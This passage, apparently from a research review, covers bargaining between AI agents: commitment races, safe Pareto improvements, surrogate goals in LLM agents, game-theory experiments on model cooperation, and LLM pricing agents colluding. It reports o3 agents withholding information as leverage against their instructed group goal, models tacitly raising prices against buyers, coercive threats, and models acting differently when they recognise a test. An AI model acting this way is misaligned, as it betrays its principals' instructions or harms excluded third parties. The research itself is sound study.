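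One objection is that ruinous threats and fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people can't commit themselves for life on a whim, while an AI might do so by changing its code. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or may have little reason to care about their reputation. Transparency can help enforce promises, but it may also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

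Another objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous will see the trap. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit comes early, possibly before the AI has thought enough to see it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends only the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. The original advice would also have two AIs commit without knowing each other's commitments, which is how they come to make incompatible demands. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and doesn't think disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

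### Why softening the conflict may not help

If the parties can't reliably avoid a clash, they could try to make it less harmful. Suppose a clash in the demand game leaves each party with 30 instead of nothing. Demanding 60 is then less risky, so each party does it more often, two times in three in the new symmetric equilibrium. A party that demands 60 gets it a third of the time and gets 30 otherwise, which again averages 40.

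| Payoff from a clash | How often each demands 60 | How often they clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 9 | 40 |
| 30 | 2 in 3 | 4 in 9 | 40 |

Making a clash milder made it four times as common and left both parties no better off. Making it harsher makes it less common and also leaves the average at 40. The one-sided equilibria don't change, because the parties never clash in them.

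This pattern isn't a general law. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) studies a different bargaining game and finds that the probability of conflict can rise or fall as conflict becomes more damaging. But making conflict less damaging can change what the parties demand. If each party had kept demanding 60 only one time in three after the clash payoff rose to 30, each would have averaged 43.3. To get that gain, they need a way to reduce the damage from a clash without changing how often they demand 60.

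### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert, and each can send an army or only its leader. By default both send armies, because an unarmed country risks invasion. If both demand the desert, they go to war.

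In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, if both countries demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is one in sixteen and each country averages 0.75.

Suppose that both countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The game hasn't changed for the representatives, so they should demand the desert as often as before. But when both demand it, nobody fights and each country actually gets 1, so the average rises to 1. Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise either could gain by secretly sending an army.

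Formally, one game is a safe Pareto improvement on another if every original player is certain to do at least as well when the representatives play the new game as when they play the old one. The proof for the desert example assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Neither country needs to know which equilibrium its representative would choose, or how likely a war was.

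Parties in the demand game may fail to agree on a coin toss between the two one-sided outcomes, though it would give each of them an average of 50. A party that expects to get 60 without a deal would refuse, and a party that doesn't expect this has a reason to pretend that it does. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to ordinary agreements. Even parties that can commit to any deal may disagree about what would happen without one, so they can't agree which deals would benefit them both.

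Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how outsiders can help. In the demand game, the parties could write down their demands and commit to dividing the pie peacefully whatever they wrote. Each party would receive its payoff from the table, and an investor would receive the rest. If both wrote 60, the investor would get all 100, and if both wrote 40, the investor would get 20. In the symmetric equilibrium, the investor's share averages 100/9 + 20 × 4/9 = 20. If the investor pays 20 in advance for the right to that share, each party gets 10 on top of its usual average of 40, and none of the pie is wasted.

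The parties have no reason to change their demands, because each pair of demands gives them the same payoffs as before, plus a fixed 10. For this to work, they have to sell the right before making any other commitments, the investor must have no influence over them, and they mustn't learn the price until afterwards. The promise to the investor also has to be very strong, because when both have written 60, they would both rather tear up the contract and share the pie.

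### Surrogate goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk has given particular attention to another kind of safe Pareto improvement, which one party can adopt by changing what its own AI cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats that would otherwise be aimed at something he values. In this case, the agent cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements.

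Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, while the advertisements would cost Alice $100 and do Bob $1,000 of damage. Suppose also that Bob's agent gives in to 60% of threats. An ordinary threat costs Bob 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $580 on average and earns Alice 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140. If she threatens to burn money instead, she still averages $140, but Bob's average loss falls to $180 because he loses nothing when she carries out the threat.

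Alice has no reason to object, as she might if Bob had committed his agent never to give in. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone. But with these numbers Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat either. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares whether money is burned, even though its owner doesn't.

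Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models, using 101 invented scenarios to compare how often a model gave in to an ordinary threat and to an equally expensive threat to burn money. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, and a three-step method came close. The model first checks whether a message threatens the surrogate goal and, if so, rewrites it as an ordinary threat. A fresh session that sees only the rewritten version then decides how to respond, because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in.

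The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell the models not to.

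The results suggest that developers could build this behaviour into an agent that only has to say yes or no. It is less clear what an agent with more options should do. Bob could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but there is no obvious equivalent when Alice burns her money. The experiments also tested only the agent receiving the threat, not whether an agent in Alice's position would trust a surrogate goal enough to target it.

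### Whether AIs would adopt them unaided

There is a good case that capable AIs would adopt such devices by themselves. A safe Pareto improvement benefits every party without requiring anyone to agree about fairness or give up bargaining power. People have sometimes done something similar, for instance by having two champions fight in place of their armies. DiGiovanni thinks AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely.

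One difficulty is that a party may fear that an agreement will lead the other side to demand more. Suppose A and B agree that a clash will leave each with 30, and A responds by demanding 60 two times in three. B then averages at most 40, as it did before, so it gains nothing by agreeing. B should join the agreement only if A's demands stay the same, and DiGiovanni considers two ways to define "the same". A could make the demands it would have made if B hadn't joined, or the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that B wouldn't join. An AI could meet the first condition and fail the second. It might demand 60 whether or not B joined, but have chosen 60 over 50 only because it expected B to join.

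The parties also have to agree on which safe Pareto improvement to use. In the demand game, they could agree that a clash will leave each with 30, or that it will leave A with 45 and B with 30. Both are better than nothing, but A prefers the second, and if the parties insist on different versions, their demands are again incompatible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied this problem in randomly generated games. Letting the parties pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments can also move the gains from one party to the other.

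*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution called renegotiation. Each party submits a program that makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and the other program also allows renegotiation, both programs propose better outcomes and accept one they agree on. Under certain conditions, each party prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the demand game, each would get at least 40 after a clash. But the proof assumes that the parties choose their programs independently and can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that they don't expect parties who refuse renegotiation to bargain harder against those who accept it.

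AIs or their developers might also rule these devices out by mistake. An AI might make a crude commitment before it has considered the alternatives. In DiGiovanni's experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal after choosing its demands may have demanded more because it knew that any threats would target something harmless.

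A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. To keep its AI aligned, a developer might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a conflict then cut the AI off from humans, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal even if both sides would benefit. DiGiovanni suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human, but the developer would have to trust the AI to recognise when this exception applied.

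## Experiments on whether more capable language models cooperate better

Most of the arguments so far have been about ideal bargainers. Researchers can also put today's language models into games with known payoffs and see whether the more capable models cooperate more successfully. The results are easy to misread, because an agent that doesn't cooperate may lack the skill, the inclination or the incentive.

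If A's agent sends junk after the two firms agree to swap research data, it may have misunderstood how the swap works, or it may be unwilling to help B even when helping wouldn't hurt A. It may also have worked out that junk earns A more whatever B does, and so served its principal well. In a single round, that last reason is enough to make defection the textbook choice, so defecting doesn't show a lack of skill.

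Recent models usually defect in one-off dilemmas, as standard game theory recommends. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their own points in four such games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about paying into a common pot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B, a small open model from Alibaba, defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated, about half the time in three of the games, and it was also the worst at pursuing the goal it was given. It sometimes recognised the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

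A useful test therefore has to remove the reason to defect, or make cooperation pay, and see which failures remain.

### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests cooperation when agents have no reason to defect. Ten agents running the same model work for 20 rounds. Each always has two tasks, and each task needs four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can ask each other for the pieces they lack, and the holder loses nothing by sending a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs, sends everything others request and submits finished tasks immediately completes 204 tasks.

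The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out why models fell short of 204 tasks. When the system makes all the requests, an agent mainly has to answer them, and when the system answers all the requests, an agent only has to ask for the right things and submit its work. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the 204.

| Model | Agents do everything | System makes the requests | System sends the information |
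|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The results had almost no correlation (0.16) with general capability, as measured by users' ratings on the Chatbot Arena site, though eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong link. OpenAI's o3 completed a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at answering requests but bad at making them, while o3 showed the opposite pattern. When the information arrived automatically, o3 did nearly perfect work, but otherwise it did very little.

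Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. The agents' private notes support this for o3, as about 39% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game called for bargaining.

Withholding doesn't explain o3-mini's results well. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and it completed far fewer tasks when the system made requests for it than when it made its own. Agents may have lost track of the many requests they received. When the system made the requests, even o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the information, which withholding can't explain.

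Hoarding didn't serve the agents' own interests either, since an agent lost nothing by sending a copy. Hoarding would make sense for an agent that wanted to beat the others or expected them to demand something in return. The o3 agents seem to have mistaken teamwork for haggling. A model trained to bargain hard for clients might well make the same mistake.

Tewolde and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on hunting stag together in the stag hunt, even though the players' interests don't conflict. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older experiment in which two players wanted to meet but preferred different places, so the fair solution was to take turns. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, but didn't act on the prediction. To address this, the experimenters had the model predict its partner's move before choosing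 its own.

Larger groups made cooperation harder. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the maximum possible tasks (400 with 20 agents) fell from 79% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 65% to 51%.

### When helping costs something

In a public goods game, each player can contribute to a common pot that benefits everybody. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play one for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round. The experimenters multiplied the tokens in the pot by 1.6 and divided them equally. If all seven agents share a pot, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it puts in, so each agent does better in that round by contributing nothing. But if all seven contribute their full 20 tokens, each gets 32 back.

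The prompts explained the rules but set no goal, so the contributions reflect the models' inclinations as well as their skill. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment on which the study's design was based. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less. The average was 9.2 for o1-preview, in a single run, and 5.4 for o1-mini. An o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". When most of the agents reasoned this way, they all earned less. The o1-mini agents earned 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o.

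Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation, and may impair it. Their results for o3-mini are mixed. Agents could join a group whose members could punish one another, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. As o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium to high, its contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0. The last figure, from a single run, is below the 40 that each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

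These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap between reasoning models and others may have closed since then. In *CoopEval*, models that answered without reasoning defected in one-off dilemmas as consistently as those that reasoned. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train both kinds of model on examples of written reasoning.

The company that makes a model appears to affect how much it cooperates more than the model's capability does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed similarly in competitive games such as auctions, and in games where players only needed to coordinate. In games with a temptation to defect, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time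 in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas.

The comparison between those two models is imperfect because Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each pairing, while the smaller models also played one another. The trends among small models are more reliable because those models all played under the same conditions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models were becoming more capable, so capability alone can't explain why cooperation moved in opposite directions.

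A model's cooperation rate doesn't always show how well it pursues its own payoff. In Affonso's main Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The players know that there will be ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects, as GPT-5 Nano nearly does, earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. An agent that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Gemini 3 Pro came closer to this pattern, cooperating more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, which helped its partner but gained the model nothing, because the partner could no longer retaliate.

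Other models cooperate without much regard to whether their partner can return the favour. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared open models with people in repeated games. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed.

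### When patience should pay

If the same parties will probably meet again, even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* with seven open models in four games lasting up to 500 rounds. They told the agents to aim for long-term reward and said there was a 99% chance of another round. They also varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

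Agents need some memory of past rounds to reward cooperation and punish defection, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation deteriorated as the models could see more past rounds. In the other 10, it stayed at 95% or above. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% of the time when it could see 80.

The record's contents caused the trouble. When the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented cooperation, the agents cooperated much more. Agents seem to keep seeing an early defection and retaliating for it long after a person would have forgotten it. Written reasoning often made this worse, perhaps because the agents used it to list past defections. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered directly but cooperated only 6.9% of the time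 when it reasoned first.

A modest amount of training largely removed the problem in one small model, Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues trained it on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. They then tested it on a different game, about trusting a partner with money. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 35% to 100%. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned just to cooperate rather than to think further ahead.

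The results so far allow several comparisons between a smaller or older model and a larger or newer one. The agents in the last two rows could see 80 past rounds.

| Measure | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when helping is free | o3-mini: 50.4% | o3: 16.9% |
| Tasks completed when helping is free | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 30.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 78.9% |
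| Cooperation across dilemmas | GPT-4o mini: 50.3% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Cooperation across dilemmas | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |
| Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B: 20.6% | GPT-OSS-120B: 100% |
| Cooperation in a public goods game | GPT-OSS-20B: 5.2% | GPT-OSS-120B: 4.0% |

The comparisons don't show that cooperation improves steadily with capability, but the evidence that capability makes models less cooperative is no stronger. The same larger model can do perfectly in one game and fail in another.

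More recent models give the optimists somewhat better evidence. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in two simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one, apples grow only if somebody cleans a shared river, and cleaning takes time away from picking. In the other, apples grow back faster if the agents leave some on the trees. Five agents played five trials in each world. They kept notes between trials but couldn't talk to one another.

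When all five agents ran the same model, Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both worlds, and its agents shared the gains fairly evenly. It also kept the orchard alive much longer than the other models, but every team still ate its last apple before the trial ended. In the river world, nearly every model had fewer agents cleaning as the trials went on. Some agents noticed that others were cleaning and left the work to them. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less, while Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, kept cleaning. Guo and colleagues tested only three versions of each world, so small differences between models mean little.

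The researchers also put five different models in the same world. Claude kept cleaning the river while two of the others nearly stopped, and the group did better than any single-model team except Claude's own. Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most from being in the mixed group. In the orchard, Claude soon gave up on restraint, writing notes such as "Apples held back mostly go to others". This was sensible given how its neighbours behaved, but the orchard died as quickly as it did under the weaker models. One skilled cooperator can supply a public good while earning less itself, but it can't protect a shared resource when four others are free to use it up.

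### Changing the incentives and the rules

Small changes often helped more than a better model did. In the information-sharing game, Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. With this bonus, o3 agents completed 100 tasks instead of 34, though this was still only about half the maximum, and GPT-5-mini agents completed 137 instead of 79. GPT-5-mini agents completed even more, 157, when the researchers replaced the bonus with three instructions: ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit as soon as you can. Both changes made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already doing well.

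o3's response to a bonus is good evidence that it could have cooperated all along. It also suggests that a developer who noticed the failure could partly fix it with little effort, which supports the view that the market will deal with such failures. But the developer has to notice the failure, and a remedy can backfire. Hiding the agents' revenues from one another raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

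*CoopEval* compares four institutions that should make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how each new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan is public and can depend on who else uses it, much like the flexible lawyer described earlier.
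- **Contracts.** The players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel out.

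Each agent designed a mediator or contract, the group voted on the proposals, and the winner went into use. The table shows the average payoff over all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Institution | All models equally common | After selection |
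|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too. In practice, some institutions worked much better than others, and reputation worked worst. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. As in *The Memory Curse*, giving models more information about the past did not make them more trusting.

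The last column is relevant to the earlier dispute about whether selection favours good coordinators. Without an institution, selection eliminated the models that still cooperated, whereas with repetition, mediation or contracts it eliminated those that didn't. Competition between AI agents may therefore improve cooperation considerably once suitable rules are in place, but it doesn't create those rules.

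Stronger models also made better use of the institutions. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged between 76% and 87%, compared with 58% for Qwen3-30B and 24% for GPT-4o. The two weaker models often failed to hand their decisions to a mediator when doing so would have benefited them. Most proposals were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, since the others only had to recognise it and vote for it.

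An institution such as a contract can remove most of the waste and still leave the parties with a lot to fight over. With contracts, some models took more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because it received more in payments than it made. Claude averaged 56%, and the researchers describe it as sometimes too nice, although its results varied a lot between games.

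Models don't always use an institution that could help them cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose each round between a group that allowed sanctions, meaning rewards and punishments, and one that didn't. Llama 3.3 70B chose the group with sanctions over 99% of the time, but o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time. The models that used sanctions preferred rewards, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Nobody knows whether a group of agents that rarely punishes could keep cooperating if one agent were determined to cheat.

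*CoopEval* also removed the three obstacles to cooperation described in the previous sections. Every agent knew all the payoffs, so there was no private information. The software carried out contracts automatically, so nobody could break a promise. A vote, with ties settled at random, chose a single proposal, so two agents couldn't deadlock by insisting on different ones. The experiment shows that current models can use good institutions when somebody provides them, which is encouraging for trade between firms under a common legal system. It provides much less evidence about rivals who have no such system and would have to build one together.

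### What small games can show

Some researchers who work on cooperation between AI systems doubt that more experiments of this kind will reveal much about advanced agents. The games leave out most of what makes real negotiations difficult. Richer scenarios include some of these difficulties, but make it hard to tell whether a model failed to cooperate or failed to follow a complicated situation. The Prisoner's Dilemma also appears in many textbooks, so a model may be repeating what it has read about the game. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

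Measured cooperation can also depend on details that ought to be irrelevant. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the payoffs were penalties. In the basic version, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a single factor, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. Like stating prices in cents rather than dollars, this gives a player no new reason to cooperate or defect.

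Cooperation still changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Han and colleagues conclude that a cooperation rate is not a fixed trait of a model. This weakens any ranking of models based on a single version of a game, including several of the comparisons above. It is less of a problem for experiments that change one thing, such as adding a contract or a bonus, and hold the rest constant.

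Another objection is that if a model doesn't pursue goals consistently, its cooperation may be an accident, and a successor with more consistent goals may not cooperate. GPT-4o's random choices are an example. Training for helpfulness probably also explains some of the generosity of today's chatbots, and the faithful delegates that Dafoe expects firms to want may be less generous. The objection is somewhat weaker now that models are more strategic, since Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in the final round was hardly an accident.

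The critics propose studying the properties of agents that lead to cooperation or conflict. These include whether an agent can predict what others will do, keeps a promise that is no longer in its interest, looks for deals that benefit everyone, and wants to finish ahead of its rivals. Researchers would need to find out how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and then use many different tasks to measure how strongly a given model has it. The Mistral-7B experiment is an example of the first step, because researchers trained the model to reason differently and observed the effect on cooperation. Counting how often o3's notes mention leverage is a crude way of doing the second.

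Games would still be useful for checking predictions. Suppose tests show that after a partner defects, one model keeps retaliating and another soon cooperates again. Researchers could predict how often the two will cooperate over 500 rounds, then run the game to check. If the prediction is wrong, the list of properties is probably incomplete or defines a property badly, a risk the proposal's supporters acknowledge.

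Few of these properties are good or bad in themselves. An agent that forgives easily can end a cycle of retaliation, but a partner that notices how easily it forgives can cheat it repeatedly. The proposed list also includes skill at persuasion, deception and coercion, which can help an agent reach an agreement without making that agreement better for the other side.

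## Better bargaining used for coercion, collusion and exclusion

Coercion mostly uses the same skills as cooperation, so developers can't simply leave those skills out. Suppose the manufacturer's agent in the supply contract works out that the retailer's shelves will be empty by Friday, a week before the next delivery is due. Delivering early would be worth 300 to the retailer and would cost the manufacturer 50, so the agent could offer it for 175 and leave each firm 125 better off. Or it could threaten to deliver a week late, which would cost the retailer a further 300, and demand 250 to keep to the agreed date. Both the offer, which creates 250 of value, and the threat, which creates none, depend on working out when the retailer will run out of stock.

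Binding promises also help with both cooperation and coercion. Criminals who lock a firm's files and demand a ransom have to convince the firm that paying will get the files back. If the files are worth 100 to the firm and it sees a 40% chance that the criminals will keep their word, it will pay at most 40. If the criminals could bind themselves to unlock the files, the firm would pay up to 100, so an honest promise would more than double the ransom they could collect.

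Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from others through threats or force. For example, in a test scenario by Oesterheld and colleagues, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. Collusion is cooperation, often secret, that undermines a competition other people rely on, as when students share answers in an exam. Exclusion means making an agreement at the expense of people who have no part in it. At Munich in 1938, Britain, France, Italy and Germany agreed that Germany would annex part of Czechoslovakia, whose government was excluded from the talks.

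Coercion leaves its victim worse off than if the two parties had never met. Collusion and exclusion, by contrast, can be examples of successful, skilled cooperation, because everyone who joins the agreement gains and the harm falls on others.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

Sellers who would all like to charge more face a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers, each with a unit cost of 1. In the one-round equilibrium, which serves as the competitive benchmark, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. If they all charge 2.05, as a single owner of all four firms would, they earn 0.20 each. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each of the others with 0.08.

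In this dilemma, outsiders are better off if the players fail to cooperate. Under the model's demand formula, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.48 and costs buyers 0.66. The share of buyers who buy nothing rises from 2% to 24%.

Lee had language models set prices for 200 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, and they were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. When all four sellers ran Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a small DeepSeek model. GPT-5 Nano captured none of it, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which is even worse for buyers. These were the cheapest models each company offered, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so this kind of collusion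 doesn't require great capability.

Greater capability doesn't seem to remove collusion either. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) first reported high prices among pairs of GPT-4 agents, and its 2026 revision reports similar results for GPT-5.2. The GPT-4 agents wrote plans between rounds, and those whose instructions led to higher prices wrote more about avoiding price wars. When the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The same fear of retaliation kept the two firms honest in the repeated data swap.

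*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences between sellers disrupt collusion. Most of the agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the short-sighted agents, the patient ones had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
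| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in capability between sellers gave buyers almost no protection. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it, and these different roles helped them collude. Adding more sellers eventually protected buyers, but three sellers charged more than two, and four sellers still colluded heavily in Lee's markets.

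Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets as a group were no less collusive than markets where every seller ran the same model. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to open with the highest price, and the other models followed a few cents below. Gemini therefore earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, just as the model that kept cleaning the shared river earned less than its neighbours. If a regulator punished the seller that raised prices first, it would punish the one that gained least from the collusion.

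The way a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as its choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that read the full record of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when all the agents saw only summaries of past results and, every 25 rounds, set probabilities for charging different prices. A firm could choose the second design, but it has little reason to if the first earns more.

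Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion between pairs of sellers, while outside enforcement did.

These markets are all simulated, with a handful of sellers and a fixed set of products. Field evidence is consistent with the simulations, though it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

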